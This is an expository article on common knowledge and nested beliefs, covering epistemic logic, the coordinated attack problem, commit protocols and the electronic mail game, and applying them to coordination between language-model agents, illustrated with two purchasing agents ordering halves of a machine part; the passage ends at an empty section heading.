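# Nested beliefs and common knowledge in coordination among language-model agents

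## What it means for agents to know what other agents know

In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The idea grew out of attempts to explain how people coordinate when each person's best move depends on what the others will do. Language-model agents now face the same difficulty, as organisations have begun to assign work to several of them at a time. These agents divide tasks, negotiate and share budgets with partners whose information and permissions differ from their own.

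A small example shows the difficulty. A factory needs a machine part that comes in two halves from two suppliers. Agent A has to order one half and agent B the other, and one half alone is worthless. A works under a spending limit, which may block its order, and B may or may not know this. If B knows that the limit blocks A, it can simply hold off, and the factory loses nothing but time. The case in which the limit leaves A free to buy is harder. B should then order only if it expects A to order, and A only if it expects B to. So A has reason to ask whether B has heard that the limit is no obstacle, B has reason to ask whether A knows that B has heard, and it is not obvious where the asking may stop. (Logicians study this regress as the coordinated attack problem.)

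A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or sending messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which ordinary software feeds the model observations, turns its text into actions such as a purchase order, and keeps some memory of earlier steps. The model writes a plan, acts, reads the result and plans again. A pipeline that calls a language model at preset points does not count as an agent, because programmers decided the order of the steps in advance.

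"Knows" can have a minimal meaning for a language-model agent. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of household tasks for teams of agents, counts an agent as knowing a fact once it has observed the fact or received it in a message. An experimenter can check this from a log, but the definition leaves open whether the agent uses the fact, which matters a good deal.

### Private, shared and common knowledge

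Let p stand for the sentence "A's limit blocks its order", and let E(p) mean that A and B both know p. Shared knowledge to depth 1 is E(p), to depth 2 is E(E(p)), and to depth 3 is E(E(E(p))). Common knowledge means that every statement in this infinite sequence is true. Many authors call shared knowledge "mutual knowledge".

| Level | What it says about A's limit | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
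| Private knowledge | A knows that its limit blocks the order. Nothing follows about what B knows. | The limit appears only in A's own instructions. |
| Shared to depth 1 | A and B both know that the limit blocks A's order. | A manager tells B about the limit in a message that A does not see. |
| Shared to depth 2 | In addition, A knows that B knows about the block, and B knows that A knows about it. | The manager privately tells each agent that the other one knows. |
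| Shared to depth 3 | In addition, A knows that B knows that A knows about the block, and B knows that A knows that B knows about it. | The manager sends another pair of private messages, one level up. |
| Common knowledge | Every sentence of this kind is true, however long. | The manager posts the limit in a channel where each agent sees the other reading. |

With two agents, each level adds only two new sentences, because in the standard logic an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. "A knows that A knows" is therefore equivalent to "A knows". With a third agent the count grows faster, and depth 3 alone adds twelve.

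Each round of private messages adds one level of nested knowledge, and no finite number of rounds produces common knowledge. A public event, which everyone witnesses while seeing the others witness it, supplies every level at once. *Common Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. When one of them says it aloud, they all learn something about what the others know, though nothing new about the instructor. In another example from the entry, a waiter spills gravy on a guest and says "It was my fault" when she is already glaring at him. He already knows that he is at fault and that she knows it, but his apology lets her know that he knows.

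Knowledge in this logic implies truth, so nobody can know that the limit blocks A if it does not. Without that requirement, the same definitions describe belief, which is often the better word for what agents have. B may believe that the limit blocks A because B is relying on a figure that the manager has since raised. Or A may assume that B knows about the limit because A does, an error that psychologists call the curse of knowledge. "A believes that B knows A's limit" is a nested belief, a belief about a belief, and it can be false even when every belief about the limit itself is true.

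### Where the concept comes from

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). He wanted to explain conventions, in which several ways of coordinating would serve equally well and people follow one because they expect others to. The sociologist Morris Friedell had set out a mathematical treatment in a technical report two years earlier. The published version, *On the structure of shared awareness* (Friedell, 1969), models sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks..." with an algebra in which each person's beliefs act as an operator. The economist Robert Aumann then brought the idea into probability theory in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which defines common knowledge between two people by the same unending list. It proves that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities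 for some event are common knowledge between them, those updated probabilities must be equal. Under these assumptions, A and B could not openly hold different estimates of the chance that a supplier will deliver.

Common knowledge seems to require people with finite minds to know every item on an infinite list. Lewis addressed this objection by replacing the list with a short set of conditions that generates it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, some state of affairs must serve as a basis, such as the manager's post in the joint channel. Both agents know that the post is there. Anyone who knows this can tell that both agents know it, and can infer that the limit blocks A. The agents also reason alike about the post, meaning that if one of them can draw a conclusion from it, that agent knows that the other can too. Every level of the list follows from these conditions.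 Nobody has to think infinitely many thoughts, because Lewis was describing what people have reason to believe, whether or not they actually believe it.

For language-model agents, the assumption that they reason alike seems the most likely to fail. Two copies of one model with similar instructions may well draw the same conclusions from a post, but agents from different developers may not, and neither has much reason to assume that the other will. A shared channel is therefore a good basis for common knowledge only to the extent that both agents interpret it in the same way.

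### Depth in the group and order in the agent

Depth describes a fact and a group: how far up the list the group's knowledge of that fact goes. A different measure describes a single agent's reasoning. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them, and its order is the number of levels at which an agent models its partner's reasoning. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define the orders recursively, and their definition carries over to the machine part:

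- An order-0 B treats A as part of the surroundings. It looks at the state of the purchase and picks the action that seems best.
- An order-1 B assumes that A is an order-0 agent, predicts A's action on that basis, and picks the action that goes best with it. If B knows that the limit blocks A, it predicts no order from A and holds off.
- An order-2 B assumes that A is an order-1 agent. It works out what A expects B to do, predicts A's action from that expectation, and responds.

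An agent of order k predicts its partner's action by simulating the reasoning of an agent of order k − 1, then chooses its own best reply. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2, arguing that people seldom go further.

Either measure can be high while the other is low. If the manager posts A's limit where both agents see it, Lewis's conditions hold and both agents have reason to believe every sentence on the list, but an order-0 B will still order its half because it doesn't consider what A will do. If only A knows the limit, an order-2 B can reason about what A expects, but B will not learn from this that the limit exists.

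Juneja and colleagues state that if success depends on knowledge nested to depth d, the task requires theory of mind of order d − 1. For example, if A must act on knowing that B knows that the limit blocks A, that knowledge is nested to depth two. A therefore needs first-order theory of mind, which means reasoning about what B knows.

Papers start counting orders of reasoning at different numbers, so a result for "second-order" reasoning can mean two different things. For example, an agent that models only what its partner knows has order 1 under the definition of Mu and colleagues. The text of *EnactToM* agrees, but a table in the same paper lists it as order 2. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) starts at −1, so the same agent has a "depth of mentalizing" of 0.

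### Where an agent's limits come from

A's spending limit is a permission that determines what A has authority to do. A safety limit covers actions that an agent's training, instructions or surrounding software are meant to prevent for safety reasons. For example, A might decline to buy a chemical because it could be used to make a weapon. The levels of knowledge apply to both kinds of limit in the same way, but the limits are located in different places, which affects how much B could find out about them.

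Access controls are rules in the software around the model. For example, the purchasing system rejects any order from A above a certain sum, whatever A writes. Such a rule is definite and stays fixed until someone edits it, and an operator can publish it in a register that both agents can read. Even without a register, B may see a rejected order in a log. Access controls are therefore the easiest limits to turn into common knowledge, though A may not know of one until the system rejects an order.

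Written instructions are text that a developer or manager gives the model, such as "do not spend more than 400 dollars without approval". A can read them, but B usually has to rely on A's report of them, which can be incomplete or wrong. B also has to allow for the chance that A will misread the instructions or fail to follow them, since nothing outside the model enforces them.

Trained refusals are the least visible limits on an agent. Developers train models to decline certain requests, but the resulting tendency is spread across the model's numerical weights, so B has no list of rules to look up. B can watch A refuse, or ask A what it would refuse, but neither is conclusive. Reid and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can sharply alter an agent's behaviour, and that an agent may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. One refusal is therefore limited evidence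 about the next request. A may also be unable to predict its own refusals, in which case not even A knows the limit. If B runs on the same model as A, its own tendencies are probably a fair guide to A's, but otherwise B has little basis for predicting what A will refuse.

Little evidence shows whether agents take their partners' limits into account, though Juneja and colleagues saw agents repeatedly ask a partner to act in a room the partner could not enter.

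### Working out a belief, thinking to do so, and acting on it

Suppose the limit blocks A, B does not know this, and A could send a warning. A may be unable to work out that B does not know. It may be able to work this out but never consider it because nobody asked. Or it may reach the right conclusion but still order nothing and send no warning, so B buys a useless half. Published tests provide much more evidence about some of these failures than others.

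Most theory-of-mind benchmarks measure the ability to answer a direct question about someone's beliefs. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls this literal theory of mind and distinguishes it from functional theory of mind, which is using such beliefs in dealings with a partner. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that the small open model Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified a character's mental state in short stories 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do next only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%, so the model was evidently making a consistent mistake. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised the figure to 63.2%. All three models in the study were small,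 so the exact numbers should not be assumed to hold for the strongest current systems. High scores on the classic stories are also somewhat suspect because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, those stories and their answers are all over the internet and so probably in the training data.

A direct question cannot test whether a model thinks about a partner's beliefs without a prompt, because the question is itself a prompt. Wagner and colleagues argue more generally that an agent must decide whether to model the other party, and how deeply, before it can draw the correct inference. They find that benchmarks almost always test only the inference. As a check, they asked models to state what order of reasoning each question in two benchmarks required. GPT-4o was nearly perfect, which suggests that the wording of the questions reveals the required order.

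A persuasion game comes closer to testing initiative. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had players persuade a scripted partner to choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. When the display listed what the partner knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. When players had to ask for that information, people succeeded in 29% of games, and o1-preview did not do reliably better than the researchers' 10% chance baseline. The language models in the study asked about everything the partner knew and wanted in at most 23% of games, while people did so in about 40%. The result shows that a model can use information about a partner's knowledge and goals well when given it, yet fail when it has to ask for it. However, o1-preview dates from September 2024, so this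 is weak evidence about current models.

Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how well models act on what others know. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a text game close to A's situation. Objects move between containers while characters enter and leave a room, and the player may tell a teammate something, ask for information, or pass. The player loses half a point for telling, so telling helps only if the teammate does not already know. The best models were nearly perfect when they could write out their reasoning first, but models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to choose at once. *EnactToM* instead has agents work through many turns with few messages. On the harder half of its tasks, seven leading models answered 45.0% of belief questions correctly on average, and none completed any task in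 all three attempts.

That comparison is unnecessarily harsh, because it compares an average with a score that requires three successes in a row, on tasks developed from earlier failures. Counting single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. The gap is still wide, and poor navigation probably doesn't explain it, because agents with full information had first completed every task in a trial. A more likely explanation is that Ackerman's game poses one decision and lists the possible moves, while in a household task the agent has to notice, somewhere in a long sequence, that a partner needs to be told something. On the easier half of *EnactToM*, both Gemini models scored higher on the tasks than on the belief questions. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of attempts and answered 27.5% of the belief questions correctly, so a poor score on direct questions does not rule out good coordination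 either.

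## What epistemic logic proves about acting together

The failures described so far occur when agents fail to work out a belief or to use it. Some coordination failures would remain even if every agent reasoned perfectly, because the agents could never obtain the knowledge that joint action requires. Researchers can use epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, to prove which failures these are.

### Worlds an agent cannot rule out

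Logicians define knowledge using possible worlds. A world is one complete way things could be, including which messages have arrived. An agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every world the agent's information leaves open. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) applied this definition to networks of computers. A computer's information is its history, meaning what it started with and every message it has since sent or received. A computer cannot tell two worlds apart if its history is the same in both. K_A(f) means that agent A knows f, E(f) that everyone in the group knows f, Eᵏ(f) that the group has shared knowledge of f to depth k, and C(f) that f is common knowledge.

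In the harder case of the machine part, A's limit may leave it free to order. Let f stand for "A is free to order". Suppose that A sends B a message only if f is true, B confirms any message it receives, and either message may be lost. There are then four possible worlds.

| World | What has happened | Worlds A cannot rule out | Worlds B cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | The limit blocks A, so A sends nothing. | w0 | w0, w1 |
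| w1 | A is free, but its message goes astray. | w1, w2 | w0, w1 |
| w2 | A's message arrives, but B's confirmation goes astray. | w1, w2 | w2, w3 |
| w3 | Both messages arrive. | w3 | w2, w3 |

The model forms a chain, in which each link bears the name of the agent that cannot tell its two ends apart:

```
w0 ---B--- w1 ---A--- w2 ---B--- w3
```

Eᵏ(f) holds in a world exactly when f is true in every world within k links of it, so counting links gives the depth of knowledge. From w3, two links lead no further than w1, where f is true, but a third leads to w0, where f is false. So even when both messages arrive, A and B share knowledge of f only to depth 2. B cannot rule out that its confirmation was lost, in which case A would not know whether B had received the first message. Common knowledge requires f to be true in every world on the chain. Another confirmation would add a world at the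 right-hand end and one more level of knowledge, but w0 would still be connected.

Common knowledge also has a finite definition. C(f) is equivalent to E(f and C(f)), meaning that everyone knows both f and that f is common knowledge. Logicians call C(f) a fixed point because it appears on both sides of the equivalence. Other sentences also solve the equation X = E(f and X), including any contradiction, so Halpern and Moses define common knowledge as the greatest solution, the one that is true wherever any other solution is true. Suppose that whenever a certain event has happened, everyone knows both f and that the event has happened. It follows that the event makes f common knowledge. Lewis's basis, such as the manager's post in the joint channel, works in much this way.

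The equation implies that if f is common knowledge, every agent knows that it is. No agent can therefore reach that state before the others, so all their histories must change together at the instant f becomes common knowledge.

### Announcing what everyone already knows

The muddy children puzzle shows what a public announcement adds. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father announces, "At least one of you has mud on your head." He then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that they are muddy, and they all answer at the same time. The children are truthful and reason perfectly.

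If only one child is muddy, she sees no mud on anyone else and answers "yes" at once. If Alice and Bob are both muddy, each answers "no" the first time, because each sees mud on the other. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered "yes". He did not, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer "yes" the second time. With three muddy children, the same argument takes one more round. In general, if k children are muddy, they all answer "yes" to the k-th question and not before.

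When two or more children are muddy, every child can see mud before the father speaks, but without his announcement they would answer "no" forever. Halpern and Moses explain that the announcement deepens what the children know about each other's knowledge. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, then before the announcement Alice knows that someone is muddy but doesn't know that Bob knows it, because she can't rule out that Bob is the only muddy child. More generally, when k children are muddy, the group starts with shared knowledge to depth k − 1 and needs depth k. The announcement supplies that level and all higher ones. It would not have helped if the father had told each child the same thing privately, without the others noticing.

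The muddy children puzzle doesn't require common knowledge. A finite depth of nested knowledge is always enough, though the depth needed grows with the number of muddy children. Three muddy children require depth 3, and thirty require depth 30.

### Why confirmations never suffice

No finite depth of nested knowledge is enough to solve the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no initial plan and can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a proposal to attack at dawn but will not attack without knowing that it arrived. The second general sends a confirmation but will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived.

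Suppose some set of rules guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, and that they sometimes attack under these rules. Of all the possible nights that end in an attack, choose one on which the fewest messages arrive beforehand.

1. At least one message arrives on that night, because the generals had no plan and would not attack without hearing anything.
2. Consider the last message to arrive. Its sender receives nothing afterwards, so the sender would have exactly the same information if the enemy had captured that messenger and every later one.
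3. The sender would therefore attack on this second night too, at the same time.
4. Since the rules guarantee a joint attack, the other general would also attack.
5. But fewer messages arrive on the second night than on the first, and the first was supposed to have the fewest.

The contradiction means that under any such rules the generals never attack, even on a night when every messenger gets through.

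Halpern and Moses use two theorems to trace the impossibility to common knowledge. First, whenever generals following correct rules attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. Second, if messages can always be lost, and a sender who hears nothing back can never rule out that its message was lost, then a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. For example, agents with a shared clock can still have common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Confirmations can give the generals nested knowledge to any finite depth, but an attack requires it at every depth.

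The problem requires the generals to act simultaneously, with no chance of error, over a channel that may lose messages. Halpern and Moses prove that even if the generals may attack at different times, no rules can guarantee over such a channel that if one attacks, the other eventually will, except rules under which neither ever attacks. A and B do not have to order their halves at the same moment, but they face the same obstacle if neither would order without hearing from the other.

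Guaranteed delivery is not enough for simultaneous action either. Suppose that a message always arrives, either at once or after a delay of ε seconds, and doesn't record when it was sent. The sender has to wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows it arrived. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds. If ε is a millisecond, the two complete a thousand rounds in a second, but simultaneous action requires common knowledge, which would take infinitely many rounds.

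Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact can become common knowledge in a practical system, because there is always some uncertainty about timing. The same is true of people, such as the muddy children, who do not all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant. The public event of the previous section and the manager's post are therefore both idealisations.

A shared clock removes this difficulty. If a message includes the time it was sent, and everyone knows the longest possible delay, its content becomes common knowledge once that delay has passed. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives an example with two newspapers that receive a secret through messages with known time limits. The secret becomes common knowledge between them when the last limit expires, without any confirmation.

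It also helps if the generals don't require certainty. They can follow rules, such as sending many messengers, that ensure that if one general attacks, the other very probably will too. Common p-belief, which replaces knowledge with a sufficiently high probability, is used to work out how much certainty they need.

### When less is enough

Many joint tasks require much less knowledge than the generals need. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) derives how much a task requires from the principle that if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing the condition is necessary too. For example, a cash machine that must pay only customers in credit has to know that a customer is in credit before paying. If it paid without knowing this, it would also pay in some situation where it has the same information but the customer has no money. The principle assumes that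 an agent's information determines what it does.

When actions must be simultaneous, applying the principle repeatedly produces common knowledge. When they must happen in a fixed order, it produces a short chain of nested knowledge. If B orders only after seeing A's order in the purchasing log, B needs to know that A has ordered. A already knows this, so shared knowledge to depth 1 is enough. A third agent that had to wait for B would need to know that B knew about A's order. Each further agent adds one level, and agents need knowledge only about those who act before them.

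This arrangement protects B but not A. Under Moses's definition, the first action can happen without the second, but not the reverse. If B crashes, or a limit of its own blocks it, A is left with a half that is useless by itself. Acting in turn therefore fully solves the problem only if A can return its half or has some other assurance that B will follow.

Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge for tasks that need all the agents to act but not at the same instant. A fact is eventual common knowledge when everyone will at some point know both the fact and that it is eventual common knowledge. A channel that delivers every message, however late, can provide this. Eventual common knowledge suits the machine-part example, provided that each agent reliably places its order once it knows. This fixed-point definition is stronger than the endless list of "everyone will eventually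 know" levels. If the generals' messengers all arrived and the confirmations went on forever, every finite level would hold, but the generals would still lack eventual common knowledge.

Timestamped common knowledge replaces "now" with a reading on each agent's own clock. When its clock reads 15:00, each agent knows the fact and knows that the other will know it when the other's clock reads 15:00. If the clocks agree exactly, this is ordinary common knowledge at 15:00. If they may differ by up to ten seconds, it lets the agents act within ten seconds of each other. If it is certain only that every clock will reach 15:00 at some time, this is eventual common knowledge. Language-model agents that work in turns can use the round number as the clock reading.

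*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) proposes changing the definition of common knowledge itself. It ties each agent's knowledge to an event instead of a moment. For example, A knows when it sends a message that B will know when it receives the message that A knew when sending it, and so on. On this definition, a note sent by carrier pigeon can be common knowledge even if it takes seven or eight hours to arrive, as long as pigeons always arrive, because the sending and the arrival must either both happen or both not happen.

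In one of their examples, two generals without accurate clocks want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. An emissary leaves around noon and is certain to arrive within two hours, so one general can prepare when the emissary leaves and the other when the emissary arrives. The delay does no harm here, but the plan would fail if the emissary might never arrive. For A and B, a message queue that keeps each message until the recipient has read it is therefore more useful than any number of confirmations over a channel that may drop them.

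Agents can also behave as if they had common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show that this is consistent as long as no agent ever encounters evidence against it. If a sender treats a message as common knowledge on sending it, that belief is briefly false, until the message arrives, and the risk is that an agent acts on it before then.

### Commit protocols and timeouts

Database engineers have long faced a version of the machine-part problem. A bank transfer between two computers has to take effect on both or on neither. The classic solution is two-phase commit. A coordinator asks every participant whether it can proceed, and a participant that votes yes must stay ready to do so. If all vote yes, the coordinator tells them to go ahead. Otherwise, it tells them to cancel. The participants don't have to carry out the decision simultaneously. Hadzilacos showed in *A knowledge theoretic analysis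 of atomic commitment protocols* that two-phase commit reaches the decision to commit with the minimum knowledge necessary.

Two-phase commit also cannot guarantee progress. Suppose B has voted yes and then hears nothing. It cannot order its half, because the coordinator may have cancelled, and it cannot withdraw, because A may already have received the instruction to buy. B has to wait, possibly for a long time. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) reduces this risk with a protocol called Paxos Commit, which uses 2F + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as F + 1 are working. Five coordinators can therefore survive two failures, but the protocol sends more messages than two-phase commit. When messages can be lost, every protocol of this kind can leave some participant waiting.

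The effect of a timeout depends on when it expires. Before voting, B can safely give up and vote no. After voting yes, B can proceed only by guessing what the coordinator decided, which loses the guarantee because a wrong guess leaves the factory with one half of the part.

Developers have begun to build similar mechanisms for language-model agents. *Atomix* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls into transactions and holds back irreversible effects until the transaction commits, because restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state does not recall an email or cancel a booking. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes software that guarantees the pattern of communication. A developer specifies which agent sends what kind of message to which, and the software generates a program for each agent. Whatever the language models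 write, these programs cannot reach a deadlock, in which every agent waits for another. The guarantee does not cover the messages' content, so A could still send B the wrong price.

Both designs reduce what the agents have to work out about one another. If the purchasing system held each order until both were ready, neither A nor B would need to consider what the other knew.

### Agreeing in the same round when agents fail

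Some tasks require simultaneous action. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, mentions the fair release of stock market information and the control of moving parts in an aeroplane. The agents in such systems have synchronised clocks and a known limit on message delay, so common knowledge is possible. The difficulty is that some agents may fail.

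In *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025) study n agents, up to t of which may crash. Each agent starts with a 0 or a 1, and they exchange messages in rounds. If an agent crashes partway through a round, its messages may reach only some of the others. All the surviving agents must settle on the same value in the same round, and at least one agent must have started with that value. The best rule is to decide on a value as soon as it is common knowledge among the survivors that some agent started with it.

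In a run without any crashes, this takes at least t + 1 rounds or n − 1 rounds, whichever is smaller. Ten agents that allow for three crashes need four rounds even if none of them crashes. Three crashes can disrupt at most three rounds, so in at least one of the four, all the survivors must have received the same messages.

Early crashes can let the agents decide sooner. If the survivors among the ten agents can establish between them after one round that three have crashed, no more can crash in the second round, so they can decide after two rounds instead of four. An earlier protocol by Cynthia Dwork and Moses uses this but has to track which agents have failed. Alpturer and colleagues' protocol, SendWaste, passes on only a running estimate of how many rounds the group can save. It needs much shorter messages when many crashes are possible, and decides at most one round later.

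Van der Meyden proves that, under certain conditions, the common-knowledge rule gives the earliest possible decision among all protocols that exchange the same information. One condition is that agents do not tell each other about their decisions. His analysis also allows for agents that do not know whether they are faulty, which is a fair description of a language model that cannot predict its own refusals. Such an agent "believes" a fact if it knows that the fact is true provided that the agent is not faulty.

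The results on crashes concern agents that stop sending messages, which is a relatively easy kind of failure to handle. A language-model agent is more likely to misread something and carry on. It may also change its mind for good reasons. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that such agents revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning, so a majority in one round is an unreliable sign of agreement.

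### Choices that nobody announces

Even agents that share all the relevant facts may not know what the others will do with them. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, consider two agents that must agree on a number. One starts with 0 and the other with 1, and they exchange these values so reliably that both become common knowledge. The first agent then picks the smaller or the larger value, without announcing its choice or letting the other observe it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge if and only if the first agent's strategy is common knowledge.

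The proof matches knowledge of the strategy with knowledge of the choice, level by level. If the second agent does not know the strategy, it does not know the choice, since it has no other way to find out. If it knows the strategy but the first agent is unaware of this, the first agent does not know that its choice is known, and so on up the list. The assumption that the strategy itself is known is easy to overlook. Suppose that the machine part comes in a metric and an imperial version, and that A and B both know this. They still cannot safely order matching halves unless A announces its choice or they have a rule for choosing that both know about.

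Inferences from observed actions can also depend on knowing the actor's strategy. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Suppose player *a* sees that *b* holds a 1 and *c* holds a 2, which are playable in that order. If *a* gives *c* a hint, *b* can infer that she holds the 1, so one hint gets both cards played. This inference works only if *b* knows *a*'s strategy, and *a* can give the hint safely only if she also knows that *b* knows it.

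Two copies of one language model may be able to count on having the same strategy, but agents from different developers would probably do better to announce their choices.

### What "knows" can mean for a language model

All these proofs use a very broad definition of knowledge. An agent in the standard logic knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including every mathematical theorem that follows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes this problem, logical omniscience, as a sign of how idealised the agents are. The definition also does not require an agent to think. Moses notes that a lamp's switch, when off, counts as knowing that the lamp is unlit, because the lamp is unlit in every world where the switch is off.

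The impossibility proofs hold even without this idealisation. If perfect reasoners cannot guarantee a joint attack with the information they have, weaker reasoners with the same information cannot either, so the impossibility of coordinated attack applies to language-model agents however capable they become. The positive results may not hold for weaker reasoners. Depth 3 is enough for three muddy children only because each child draws every available conclusion and relies on the others to do the same. If Alice is clean but Bob answers "no" because he has lost track of the argument, she will wrongly conclude that she is muddy.

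*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) tries to describe more realistic agents with a logic in which an agent explicitly knows a conclusion only if it is aware of every proposition needed to infer it. Such an agent could know A's limit and the price of the part without knowing that the limit blocks the order. This agent is closer to a language model that has both figures in its instructions but never compares them.

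Another approach tests whether a model's answers commit it to anything. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses the term "epistemic obligations" for what a speaker cannot deny without incoherence. A model that names Paris as the capital of France should also choose France when asked whether Paris is in France, Portugal or Venezuela. If B says that A is free to order but then plans as though A were blocked, B probably does not know the limit in a way that is useful for coordination.

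Language models depart from the logic in other ways too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that a model's output is a random sample. Even if A knew everything B had read, it could not be certain what B would do. The same paper notes that messages between agents can drift in meaning over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. A reliable channel therefore ensures that the words arrive, but the agents may still understand them differently. The theorem about acting in order also assumes that agents remember their own actions, but an agent may not remember early messages that have dropped out of its working text.

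Engineers can avoid some of these problems by representing agents' knowledge outside the model. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) proposes a system in which a separate logical component represents what each agent knows, and a guard checks proposed actions against an authoritative record before they take effect. "B knows the limit" then has a definite meaning that an operator can check. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors base all their knowledge on one common memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge, which is also a theoretical reason to favour shared records. Language-model agents rarely meet that condition, because each has private instructions and its own way of interpreting the record.

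## How much certainty is enough when knowledge is nearly common

The generals never attack because they will not accept any chance of attacking alone. A purchasing agent can accept a small risk of paying for a useless half if the complete part is valuable enough. The acceptable risk depends on what the agents stand to gain and lose and on how they communicate, but surprisingly little on how many levels of nested knowledge they have.

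### The payoff threshold

Suppose that A and B each gain 10 if both order. An agent that orders alone loses 20, and an agent that doesn't order gets 0 whatever the other does. If B thinks that A will order with probability q, B can expect 10q − 20(1 − q) from ordering. This is at least 0 when q is at least 20/30, so B should order only if it gives A's order a probability of two thirds or more. The general rule is:

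```
threshold = loss from ordering alone / (gain from ordering together + loss from ordering alone)
```

If it is common knowledge that A's limit allows it to order, there are two equilibria, one in which both agents order and one in which neither does. In an equilibrium, neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a version of the coordinated attack problem in which the players weigh risks this way. In the machine-part example, suppose the limit blocks A one time in five, and at first only A knows whether it does. If A isn't blocked, its mail program automatically tells B. B's program confirms, A's program confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The agents can't interfere with the exchange and choose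 only after it ends. Each knows how many messages its own program sent, but not whether the last one arrived.

| World | What has happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | The limit blocks A, so no message goes out. | 0.2 |
| w1 | A is free, but the first message goes astray. | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| w2 | The first message arrives, but B's confirmation goes astray. | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.038 |
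| w3 | Two messages arrive, but the third goes astray. | 0.8 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.0361 |
| w4, w5, ... | One more message arrives each time. | 0.95 times the one before |

If A has sent one message and received no reply, the world is w1 or w2. The probability that A's message was lost is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.038), or about 0.51. If each message is lost with probability ε, this probability is ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε), which simplifies to 1/(2 − ε). The same formula applies to either agent whenever it is waiting for a reply. The result is always above one half, because a reply can be lost only if the message before it arrived, but it gets closer to one half as the channel becomes more reliable.

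This is enough to stop both agents from ever ordering:

1. If the limit blocks A, A cannot order.
2. If B has received nothing, the world is w0 or w1, and w0 has a probability of 0.2/0.24, or five sixths. Even if A orders whenever it is free, the chance of an order from A is only one sixth, so B holds off.
3. If A is free but has received no reply, there is a 0.51 chance that B has received nothing and is holding off. The chance that B orders is at most 0.49, which is short of two thirds, so A holds off too.
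4. If B has received one message and no answer to its confirmation, there is a 0.51 chance that A has received no reply and is holding off. So B holds off.
5. The same argument then applies to A with one confirmation, to B with two messages, and so on without end.

On average, nineteen messages arrive before one is lost. A and B then share knowledge to depth 19 that A is free, but neither orders. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, point out that this result is stronger than the original impossibility proof, because the generals in that proof required certainty, whereas A and B would each order if they thought the other was only 67% likely to do so.

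### Cheaper mistakes and shared losses

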